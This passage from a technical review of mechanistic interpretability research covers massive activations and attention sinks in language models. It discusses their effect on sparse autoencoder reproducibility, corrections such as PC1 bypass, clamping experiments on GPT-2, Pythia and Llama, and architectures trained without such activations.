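| GPT-2 small | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
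| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |

BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU keeps every score above a threshold. Neither penalizes large coefficients. A gated SAE penalizes the scores that determine whether a feature is active, but not the parameters that only set its size. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the coefficients themselves, sharing in the gated GPT-2 SAEs rose from 11% to 98%.

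Going back to ReLU with L1 means worse reconstruction for the same number of active features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason researchers moved to TopK and as its own reason for using it. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK might combine the advantages of both, but the coefficient $\beta$ has to be chosen carefully. In the ten-seed GPT-2 experiment, which also clipped gradients, $\beta=0.3$ ruined the SAE, leaving 53 features in use and a content FVU of 1.0. In Pythia-1.4B, $\beta=0.1$ worked well, while $\beta=10$ cut the active features to about 8 and raised the content FVU from 0.23 to 0.54.

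### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The cheapest correction is to leave out the first position. Whether it works depends on where a model's spike tokens are. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 with and without that position, in texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% |
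| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The correction works in Llama-3.1-8B only if the input starts with a BOS token. Without one, later tokens presumably carry massive activations too. When the BOS token is present, 62 features that cover PC1 fire almost exclusively on it, and only 3% of them recur. These features account for a smaller share of the total ablation damage than tiles do in Qwen, which may be why Llama's top 50 is less affected.

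Qwen-2.5-7B has no BOS token to absorb the spikes, and dropping the first position achieves almost nothing. In a further test, replacing the PC1 coefficient with its overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. Replacing it with its average at the same position left Llama's loss at 2.60, so PC1 there depends almost entirely on position. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, which is expected if the positions of some spike tokens vary from text to text.

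In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share falls from 77% to 15% when all special tokens, including BOS, are excluded from the sample. Running the model without a BOS token lowers the share to 9%, but badly damages the model's predictions. Both Gemma models have tiles, but ablating them does little damage, so the zero-ablation ranking still selects ordinary features.

In the ten-seed GPT-2 experiment, leaving out the first position when ranking SAE features raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. Leaving it out of training but not ranking gave only 40%, so any filter used in training should also be used in evaluation.

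### Corrections that change the training data

Other corrections alter the activations before they reach the SAE. Norm filtering drops tokens whose activations have extreme norms from the training data. Per-token normalization rescales every activation to the same norm and stores the original norm so that the rescaling is reversible. Whitening divides each principal component by roughly its standard deviation, so that no direction dominates the loss. Rotating the coordinates alone would not help, since squared error does not depend on the choice of axes.

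PC1 bypass, the method that Delisle and Tan propose, removes PC1 from the input and adds it back afterwards:

$$\text{input}=(I-vv^\top)(x-\mu), \qquad \hat x=\mu+b_{\text{dec}}+Dz+vv^\top(x-\mu).$$

The language model still receives its massive activations, so its attention sinks keep working, but the SAE no longer has to represent them. The table compares these methods' content FVU, measured after undoing the preprocessing. In this comparison, Bypass has 63 features plus the PC1 coefficient so that it uses no more numbers than the standard SAE.

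| Method | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Per-token normalization | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Norm filtering | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| Standard, ordinary tokens only | 0.136 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.198 |
| Norm filtering, ordinary tokens only | 0.134 | 0.228 | 0.343 | 0.195 |

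An SAE trained with norm filtering gets no spike tokens in training and fails completely on them. It is usable only if the researcher leaves the original activations in place at those tokens. In Qwen, it did worse than the standard SAE even on ordinary tokens, and the experiment does not show why.

Per-token normalization also did badly in Qwen. It stops spike tokens from dominating the loss, but undoing it multiplies any error at a spike token by the enormous norm of that token's activation, which probably explains the poor result.

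Whitening reduced Qwen's content error by 39%, slightly more than the 38% from bypass, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value and did not help Gemma-2-2B. Whitening gives much more weight to directions with little variance, so it changes what the SAE learns everywhere, while bypass changes one direction.

Outside Qwen, bypass improved reconstruction only a little. With the full 64 features plus PC1, it lowered the content FVU by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 4.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.8% and 2.2% in the other seven models tested. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the language model's loss, and bypass cut that rise by 44% in Qwen, about 10% in the two larger Pythia models and 3% in Llama.

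The gain in reproducibility is much larger and more general. Bypass raised top-50 sharing to between 73% and 99.5%. In Pythia-160M, removing one principal component raised the rate from 4% to 86%, and removing 50 raised it to 84%. In crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations together (for example, from two layers), the method raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction had no such effect.

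Bypass requires a full retraining and one extra number per token, and it means giving up on explaining PC1 in terms of features. It is also pointless where no direction dominates. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, PC1 holds 11% of the variance, and top-50 sharing was 96% without bypass and 92% with it.

For an SAE that already exists, post-hoc exclusion is simpler. The researcher computes PC1 from a sample of activations and removes from the ranking every feature whose alignment with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features in use and raises top-50 sharing to between 77.5% and 96%, about the same as with bypass. In GPT-2 small, the average damage from removing one of the top 50 features falls from 0.097 to 0.013, because the list no longer contains tiles. The SAE itself is unchanged, so its tiles still take up nearly the whole budget at spike tokens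 and its reconstruction is no better.

A more direct way to reduce the number of tiles is to initialize one feature along PC1. In GPT-2 small, this cut the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing to 68%, but it worsened the content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165.

### Do the corrected rankings find more useful features?

A feature can recur in every run and still be useless, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings find features that control a behaviour. The task was subject-verb agreement. In a prompt such as "The key near the cabinets", a donor prompt changes the subject to "keys", and a control prompt changes only the other noun. The researchers chose five features from a top 50 and added to the original prompt's activations

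$$\lambda\sum_{j}\big[z_j(\text{donor})-z_j(\text{original})\big]\,d_j.$$

The edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and the same edit taken from the control prompt did not. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds, with $\lambda=1$ unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Standard top 50 | Post-hoc exclusion | PC1 bypass | Standard, $\lambda=2$ | Post-hoc exclusion, $\lambda=2$ |
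|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 0% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

In the affected models, features from the standard top 50 scored 0%, the same as randomly chosen features. Post-hoc exclusion matched or beat bypass in GPT-2 small and Qwen, so retraining has no clear advantage for steering. The improvement is far from universal, and is absent in Pythia-160M. In a second version of the test, which edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, Pythia-6.9B stayed at 0% under every method and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near 30%. On a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, bypass raised success from 0.4% to 9.9% in GPT-2 small but changed it by no more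 than about two percentage points in most other models.

Several other results did not improve:

- Across the whole dictionary, the share of features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is unstable, but not why so many ordinary features differ between seeds.
- Classifiers built on 20 features, which judged the sentiment or topic of a text, changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.
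- When one language model described the top features and another tried to predict from the description where they fire, scores rose for GPT-2 small, three Pythia models and Qwen. They fell for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.84 to 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and slightly for Gemma-2-2B. Llama's score may have been high before because a feature that fires only at the BOS token is very easy to describe.
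- In the image model DINOv2, bypass lowered the content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of features that recur fell from 29% to 17%.

### What the released SAEs do about extreme tokens

Most users download SAEs instead of training them, and the main collections were already trained with some precautions. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also skipped the fixed prefix that marks a user's turn, because its tokens have a much larger norm and are the same in every document. He, Shu and colleagues put a begin-of-text token in front of every document for Llama Scope but excluded its activations from training. The protection in both collections comes from leaving tokens out, because they rescale activations by a single number for the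 whole dataset, which doesn't reduce one token relative to another.

According to Delisle and Tan, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small rely on per-token normalization. Qwen Scope removed activations with extreme norms but did not publish the cutoff. The last column of the table gives the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal, so the reported score does not understate the content error.

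| Collection | Treatment of extreme tokens | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | special tokens left out | 1.02 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 | per-token normalization | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | special tokens left out | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | special tokens left out | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | extreme norms left out of training only | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, extreme norms excluded | extreme norms left out throughout | about 1.03 |

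Some of these medians have exceptions. Measuring the error in the original activations instead of the normalized ones gives OpenAI's SAEs a ratio of 10.9. In Gemma Scope, the ratio reaches 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, so PC1 still holds about 36% of the variance after the special tokens are removed. Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, has a ratio of about 2.1 in the early and middle layers of the 1B model that Delisle and Tan tested. Larger Gemma 3 models have massive activations at ordinary words, so leaving out special tokens may not be enough in this family.

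The usual score, total FVU, can be badly misleading, as Qwen Scope shows. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one of its SAEs has a total FVU of 0.329 on ordinary tokens. Including the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms, which the SAE never trained on, improves total FVU to 0.225 but raises content FVU from 0.34 to 20.8. Running a Qwen Scope SAE on every token of a prompt will therefore produce reconstructions at those extreme tokens that have little to do with the original activations.

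### Dense latents

Some SAE features, called dense latents, are active on a large share of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues noticed a cluster of them in Gemma Scope, and earlier work had found them in TopK SAEs but not in gated ones. According to Delisle and Tan, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues, 2025) identified pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope that point in opposite directions along PC1.

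An SAE needs such a pair because its coefficients cannot be negative. If the PC1 coefficient is positive at some tokens and negative at others, one feature along $v$ covers the positive values and another along $-v$ covers the negative ones. Tiles fire mainly at spike tokens, while dense latents fire throughout the text. Since Gemma Scope's training data contained no BOS tokens, these pairs presumably represent variation among the remaining tokens, where PC1 still accounts for a considerable share of the variance in the middle layers. A feature that aligns with PC1 and fires often is therefore not necessarily a by-product of massive activations, but post-hoc exclusion would still remove it from the ranking.

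### Feature death has a different cause

Many SAEs contain features that never activate on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this feature death to a large average activation. Before training, a feature with encoder direction $w_i$ gives an activation the score

$$w_i^\top x=w_i^\top\mu+w_i^\top(x-\mu).$$

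The first term is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no input can lift the score above zero, so ReLU silences the feature and it receives no gradient. The ratio $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate, measures how far the constant term outweighs the varying one. For random encoder directions, the constant terms have a spread $\gamma$ times that of the varying terms. Over $N$ tokens, the largest varying term is about $C$ standard deviations, with $C\approx4.26$ for 100,000 tokens. A feature is dead if its constant term is more negative than that, which happens with probability

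$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a TopK SAE with $n$ features, a feature must also beat the competition at least once. The probability that it never does so is approximately $\Phi(t_k-C/\gamma)$, with $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$.

For $\gamma=15$, roughly the value in the protein model AlphaFold3, the formulas predict that 39% of features are dead in a ReLU SAE and that 98% are never selected in a TopK SAE with $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$. For $\gamma=1$, they predict that about one in 100,000 is dead with ReLU. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of observed death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. In AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean before training reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Otherwise, the SAE has to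 learn the mean through its bias, which is very slow when $\gamma$ is large.

Simon and colleagues describe these outliers as coordinates with a large, nearly constant value at every token, rather than spikes at a few tokens. They trained SAEs without dead features on all the language models in their study. Massive activations are a poor candidate for this mechanism because their mean is small relative to their standard deviation. A coordinate that equals $M$ at a fraction $p$ of tokens and is near zero elsewhere has a mean of about $pM$ and a standard deviation of about $M\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For one spike in a hundred tokens, this ratio is about 0.1, however large $M$ is.

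Massive activations may waste features in another way. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean from all their data, yet in the standard Qwen SAE only 5,098 of 14,336 features were active on more than about one token in a thousand, compared with 7,638 with bypass. The remaining features may be rare rather than dead, but the difference suggests that Qwen's massive activations keep some features from learning anything common.

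### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links SAE features in one layer to those in the next and uses derivatives to predict how changing one feature would change the others. The usual graph assumes that the next layer's SAE, which selects features by the TopK rule, will keep selecting the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that zeroing one feature changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the median error of the predicted change was 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores lowered the error to 0.121, but the more accurate coefficients were worse at predicting the model's choice of verb.

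Li took one position from each 2,048-token text, so probably few of the measurements are of first tokens. The way tiles work suggests that the graph should be harder to interpret at a spike token. Almost every selected feature there would be a tile, so the graph would contain dozens of nodes with large coefficients that mostly cancel one another and change with the seed. Removing a single tile would also leave a large uncancelled vector, and a derivative taken beforehand may predict the effect of the removal poorly. Comparing graphs from two seeds, with and without the spike tokens, would show how much of their disagreement comes from those tokens.

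## Why did circuit work on GPT-2 small give so little warning?

GPT-2 small, the 12-layer model behind some of the best-known circuit studies, has massive activations too. They reach around 3,000, and Li identifies the three main coordinates as 447, 378 and 138. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the first token. Researchers had published signs of them as early as 2021, yet they caused circuit researchers little trouble.

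The studies gave little warning mostly because of their methods. The best-known one compares prompts that share their opening, replaces activations with averages instead of zeros, and reads the answer at the last token. A constant value at the first token hardly affects any of these steps.

### Early sightings

Timkey and van Schijndel came across the large values in 2021 while studying why similarity scores between word vectors behave strangely. Sun, Chen and colleagues credit them with finding magnitudes up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer. Three coordinates also accounted for almost all the variation in distances between tokens. At layer 9, distances computed without the most variable coordinate still explained 99% of the variation in the original distances, but distances computed without the top three explained only 0.2%.

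Zeroing these coordinates barely changed GPT-2's predictions, but the test was unlikely to reveal that the model depends on an attention sink. It zeroed one coordinate at a time, leaving the other two in place, and only in the last four layers, where few later heads remain to use the sink.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported a more alarming result in *BERT Busters*. They disabled coordinates of GPT-2 large by zeroing the MLP output weights and biases that write to them in every layer. Disabling the most damaging one raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, and they attributed this small effect to the model's size. Disabling six at once raised perplexity more than 300-fold, or about 5.7 added to the loss.

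Most of that paper is about BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. In BERT, the affected coordinates were abnormally large at up to 95% of tokens, which makes them closer to outlier features than to massive activations. For GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues reported only the effect on the loss, so readers could not tell that the first token was special.

In 2023, Heimersheim and Turner found that the first token's norm in GPT-2 grows much faster than those of other tokens, as Sun, Chen and colleagues recount. But they were mainly studying the steady growth of the residual stream at ordinary tokens, and they left the first position out of their averages because it behaved differently. That was sensible for their purpose, but it meant treating the massive activations as an exception.

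### What the indirect object study measured

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper found a circuit of 26 attention heads that detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the other name to the output.

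These heads all act after the first token. The earliest acts just after the first "John", others act at the second "John", and the heads that copy the name act at the last token. The study also measured success as the difference between the two names' logits at that token, which carries no massive activations. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* studies a task whose answer comes at the end of the prompt too.

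To make comparison prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template and replaced the names with three unrelated ones. In the example, both prompts begin with "When", so the first token's state is identical in both and patching it would change nothing. The same is true of any template that doesn't begin with a name.

The choice of ablation also helped shield this work from the problem. Wang and colleagues first tried setting heads' outputs to zero but found the results noisy. They suggested that later components might rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias, and switched to replacing outputs with averages computed separately for each template. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* later described the role of massive activations in almost the same words. But the noise in the earlier study probably had another source, because an MLP writes the large values and zeroing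 a head leaves them in place. At most, zeroing the head removes whatever constant it copies from the attention sink.

That constant is probably small in GPT-2 small, because the first token's value vectors are much shorter than other tokens' in the middle layers. It therefore did little to distort direct logit attribution at the last token.

Ablating the MLPs might have given a clearer warning, but the main experiments did not do this. In initial tests, the model still performed well when any single MLP except the first was knocked out. The study's knockouts replaced activations with their averages, which would preserve a constant spike even if the MLP that writes it was knocked out. Replacing them with zeros might not have given a warning either, since Owen and colleagues' single-layer zeroing test barely affected some models, including GPT-2.

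The same methods would work almost as well in Llama-3-8B with a BOS token. They would work less well in LLaMA2-7B, where a full stop can also carry massive activations and may be at a different position in each prompt. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, so researchers studying it never had to deal with massive activations that change position.

### LayerNorm, sparse autoencoders and quantization

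It may seem that the mean subtraction in GPT-2's LayerNorm hid the large values, but its effect is far too small. Take a vector of $d=768$ coordinates with one value $a=3{,}000$ and zeros elsewhere. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu=\frac{a}{d}\approx 3.9, \qquad \sigma=\frac{a\sqrt{d-1}}{d}\approx 108.2.$$

Before the gains and biases, LayerNorm turns the large value into

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}=\sqrt{d-1}\approx 27.69,$$

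and RMSNorm turns it into $\sqrt d\approx 27.71$. The other coordinates become −0.036 under LayerNorm and zero under RMSNorm, so the next block receives almost the same vector from both.

The conclusion is the same if several coordinates are large. If $k$ coordinates account for all of a vector's length, subtracting the mean removes at most the fraction $k/d$ of its squared length, which is 0.4% for three coordinates. A researcher looking at the raw stream would also have seen the spike. Some analysis software moves the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, but that would only reduce the value from 3,000 to about 2,996.

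Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a partial exception to GPT-2's good record, because the top features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs were unstable. OpenAI's SAEs for the same model used per-token normalization, which may have hidden this instability.

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte even in 32-bit precision. Researchers therefore had little need to quantize it, and little chance to notice its outliers by doing so. This is a plausible reason that quantization gave little warning, but it is inferred only from the model's size.

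### Removing the three largest coordinates

Li tested whether the attention sink depends on massive activations in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. The inputs were text sequences of 128 tokens with a BOS token in front. In each model, Li set the three main coordinates to zero or to their median for the layer, before and after every layer, and did the same to three random coordinates for comparison.

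The table also includes a Kreiss constant, which measures how much repeated mixing by an attention matrix could temporarily amplify differences between positions. Li first subtracts the part that the causal mask imposes on every head. A strong sink keeps the constant close to 1. The last two rows are based on the assumption that Li lists the losses in the same order as the models.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
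|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to BOS, before | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
| Attention to BOS, after | 0.550 | 0.713 | 0.049 |
| Kreiss constant, before | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| Kreiss constant, after | 2.40 | 1.14 | 7.44 |
| Loss, before | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Loss, after | 8.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |

The sink disappears in Llama-3-8B, survives in GPT-2 small and becomes slightly stronger in Pythia-410m. Intervening on random coordinates raises the loss by at most 0.18, and in Llama-3-8B it leaves the attention measurements unchanged to three decimals. Li concludes that models with RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding create the sink through a few coordinates, while LayerNorm models create it another way.

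Li also calls the effect in Llama-3-8B "surgical", because attention from each token to itself fell only from 0.047 to 0.044 and attention to the previous token from 0.046 to 0.040. But these numbers would also fit a much broader disruption. A token at position $i$ that attends evenly to everything visible gives each token a share of $1/i$. Averaged over 128 positions, that is 0.042 for BOS and 0.042 for the token itself. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are, would average

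$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\ln i\approx 3.88.$$

Li reports that the entropy rose from 1.37 to 3.84. If that figure is an average over all positions, the intervention left attention in Llama-3-8B almost uniform. The sink clearly depends on the three coordinates, but many other attention patterns may have disappeared with it.

The losses also limit what the experiment can show. Assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of about 10.8 with GPT-2's vocabulary and 11.8 with Llama-3-8B's. The loss of 14.1 is worse than both, so at least one of the attention measurements comes from a model that no longer works. The sample was eight sequences, and the work has a single author.

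The intervention also changed the coordinates at every token, which in GPT-2 small probably destroyed more than the massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates accounted for between 67% and 81% of the average similarity between random tokens in layers 2 to 11. Only one token in 128 was at the first position, so these coordinates must also be large at ordinary tokens. If the intervention removed these same three coordinates, which seems likely, it also removed something that ordinary tokens use.

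This could explain why Li's intervention raised GPT-2's loss by 4.5, while the single-layer test by Owen and colleagues raised it by only about 0.005. But the two experiments also changed different numbers of layers, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Holding the three coordinates at zero in every layer, but only at the first token, would show how much GPT-2 depends on the massive activations themselves.

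### Raising coordinate 447

A separate, informal experiment on GPT-2 small appears to contradict the clamping result. Using one short prompt, it changed coordinate 447 by 0.1 at the BOS token only, immediately after normalization, and measured how much attention later tokens gave to BOS. In layers 4 through 11, increasing the coordinate raised attention to BOS in 99.9% of head and position combinations, and decreasing it had the opposite effect.

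The reason is visible in the queries. With $q_t$ for the query at position $t$, $x_{447}$ for the normalized coordinate and $w_{447}$ for its key weights, a small change in $x_{447}$ changes the share of attention $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{447}}=p(1-p)\,\frac{q_t^\top w_{447}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The sign depends only on whether the query points towards $w_{447}$. From layer 4 on, almost all queries do, including those from a second, longer prompt. GPT-2's heads have therefore learned to use this coordinate as a marker for the BOS token.

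Li found that the largest jump in GPT-2's massive activations came two layers before the largest jump in attention to BOS. We would also expect this order if the large values help create the sink, though it doesn't prove that they do.

### How both results can hold

The scaling experiment measured the direction of a small change, whereas the clamping experiment removed the coordinates. A coordinate can push attention towards BOS in nearly every head without being necessary for the sink. Suppose BOS has an attention logit 12 higher than those of 100 other tokens, and coordinate 447 supplies 4 of that lead. Increasing the coordinate raises attention to BOS, but removing it lowers the share only from 99.9% to 97%. This can explain only part of the result, because GPT-2's average of 0.55 means many heads are far from saturated.

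Another possible explanation is normalization. The scaling experiment intervened after normalization, so all the other coordinates kept their values, while clamping intervened before it. If the first token's other coordinates have a typical size of 1, removing the massive activations reduces the divisor from about 108 to 1, and the next block receives those coordinates about a hundred times larger than usual. They may contain a second signal that this is the first token, which the massive activations normally make too small to have much effect.

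In GPT-2, the obvious candidate for that second sign is the learned position vector that the model adds to each token's starting vector. A smaller leftover spike is less likely. In Timkey and van Schijndel's distance measurements, removing three coordinates took away most of what made the original distances vary in layers 3 to 10. If the first token had still been far from all the others, the remaining distances would have tracked the original ones much better.

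This explanation is an inference. It doesn't make clear why the queries of heads in later layers would have learned to respond to the second sign, which normally reaches those heads at about a hundredth of its ordinary strength. They might have learned this early in training, before the massive activations grew.

The surviving sink may also differ from the original more than the averages of 0.547 and 0.550 indicate. Clamping changes the queries and keys of ordinary tokens as well, and large changes in individual heads could cancel out in the averages. A head-by-head comparison would reveal this. Reducing coordinate 447 in steps from its full value to zero, only at BOS and only after normalization, could reconcile the experiments directly. If attention to BOS fell steadily, the sink would depend on the coordinate after all, and the clamping result would come from what normalization does when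 the spike is missing.

### Which difference between the models is responsible?

Li attributes the different results to architecture, but the three models differ in too many respects to show which part matters.

| Property | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Position encoding | learned vector for each position | rotation of part of each query and key | rotation of each whole query and key |
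| Layers | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| Heads share keys and values | no | no | yes |

They also had different training data and training lengths.

Position vectors cannot be the whole explanation. Pythia adds no position vectors to its residual stream, yet its sink also survives. Centring is no better, since it barely changes a vector with a massive activation. But LayerNorm models also have bias terms that Llama-3-8B lacks, and these could matter. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ added to the query and key, the attention score is proportional to

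$$(q_t+b_Q)^\top(k_j+b_K)=q_t^\top k_j+b_Q^\top k_j+(q_t+b_Q)^\top b_K.$$

The last term is the same for every token $j$, so softmax cancels it. The middle term depends on the key but not on the current token, so it lets a head favour the first token's key whatever word it is processing. Clamping does not remove $b_Q$. GPT-2 and Pythia have this term, but Llama-3-8B does not, so its heads have to produce the preference from the current token's vector. The term might help sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia survive clamping, but only if the first token's key remains distinctive without the three coordinates, and no experiment has tested this.

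Model size is just as plausible an explanation. Llama-3-8B is about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m, and larger models may concentrate the sink's signal in fewer coordinates. The number of coordinates disabled also mattered in GPT-2 large, where Kovaleva and colleagues saw little damage from disabling one and a collapse from disabling six. The top three coordinates may not be enough in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410m.

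Experiments on existing models could distinguish some of these explanations. Pythia-6.9B has the same basic design as Pythia-410m but is close to Llama-3-8B in size. If its sink survived the same intervention, size would be an unlikely explanation. Llama-3.2-1B would allow the reverse test, because it keeps RMSNorm and full rotary encoding in a much smaller model. Clamping four, six or ten coordinates in each model would show whether three were enough.

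Baroni and colleagues have also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 XL. Repeating the clamping experiment on these models and the originals would test whether the sink survives because of the rescaling that follows clamping, while keeping size and position encoding the same. However, the extra training needed to remove LayerNorm could itself change how the sink works. To separate the effects of LayerNorm and RMSNorm, researchers would need two models trained on the same data that differ only in their normalization.

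## Can a model be trained without them?

Several groups have trained language models with no massive activations, or with far smaller ones, and most of these models predict text about as well as standard ones. The best-tested method adds a learned gate to each attention head. Like most of the designs below, the gate lets a head do nothing without attending to a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* on models with up to 15 billion parameters.

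### Learned keys and values

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, both learned in training. The head treats the pair as one more token that every position can see. With $z_{tj}$ for the attention logit from position $t$ to position $j$, and $z'_t=q_t^\top k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ for the logit of the extra key, the head's output is

$$o_t=\frac{e^{z'_t}\,v'+\sum_{j\le t}e^{z_{tj}}\,v_j}{e^{z'_t}+\sum_{j\le t}e^{z_{tj}}}.$$

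The paper reports training three GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but a model this small could not predict text that well, so it is presumably the loss. Only the model with extra keys and values had no massive activations. Its heads gave most of their attention to the extra pair, even in the first layer.

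The learned sink token probably failed because it is a token in the residual stream, so the model still has to distinguish it from the others. In image transformers, extra tokens called registers have a similar effect. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations occur only at one of the four. An extra token can therefore move the spikes to a known position without removing them.

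Three simpler designs also failed to remove massive activations. One set $k'$ and $v'$ to zero, another added an extra coordinate to the queries and keys, and the third added a constant $v'$ to the head's output. The third failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that massive activations only supply a fixed bias. A head with a sink can also vary how much of the constant it adds and how much it takes from other tokens, which a plain constant doesn't allow.

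Each head also seems to need its own extra key-value pair. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink moved back to the first token when all heads in a layer shared the same extra keys and values. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested their design only on a small GPT-2, so its effect on larger models is less certain.

### An extra term in the softmax denominator

With $k'$ and $v'$ set to zero, the extra token adds $e^0=1$ to the softmax denominator and nothing to the output. This is softmax-1, also called softmax-off-by-one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash replace the 1 with $e^b$, where each head learns its own $b$. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how a gpt-oss head appends $b$ to its logits, applies softmax and discards the weight that $b$ received. The weights on real tokens can add up to less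 than one as a result.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as ordinary attention multiplied by a gate. With $Z_t=\sum_j e^{z_{tj}}$ and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function,

$$\frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{e^b+Z_t}=\sigma(\log Z_t-b)\,\frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{Z_t}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 5 and the head attends over 100 tokens, each with a logit of −3. The gate is then 0.03, and the head writes almost nothing. If one token is a strong match and its logit rises to 8, the gate rises to 0.95 and the head switches on.

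Researchers disagree about whether the learned logit removes massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss has neither massive activations nor attention sinks at real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports both at the first token of gpt-oss-20b. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 in the same model, which supports the second finding. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their plots over all layers, which could hide sinks that are strong only in alternate layers but is unlikely to hide a value that large.

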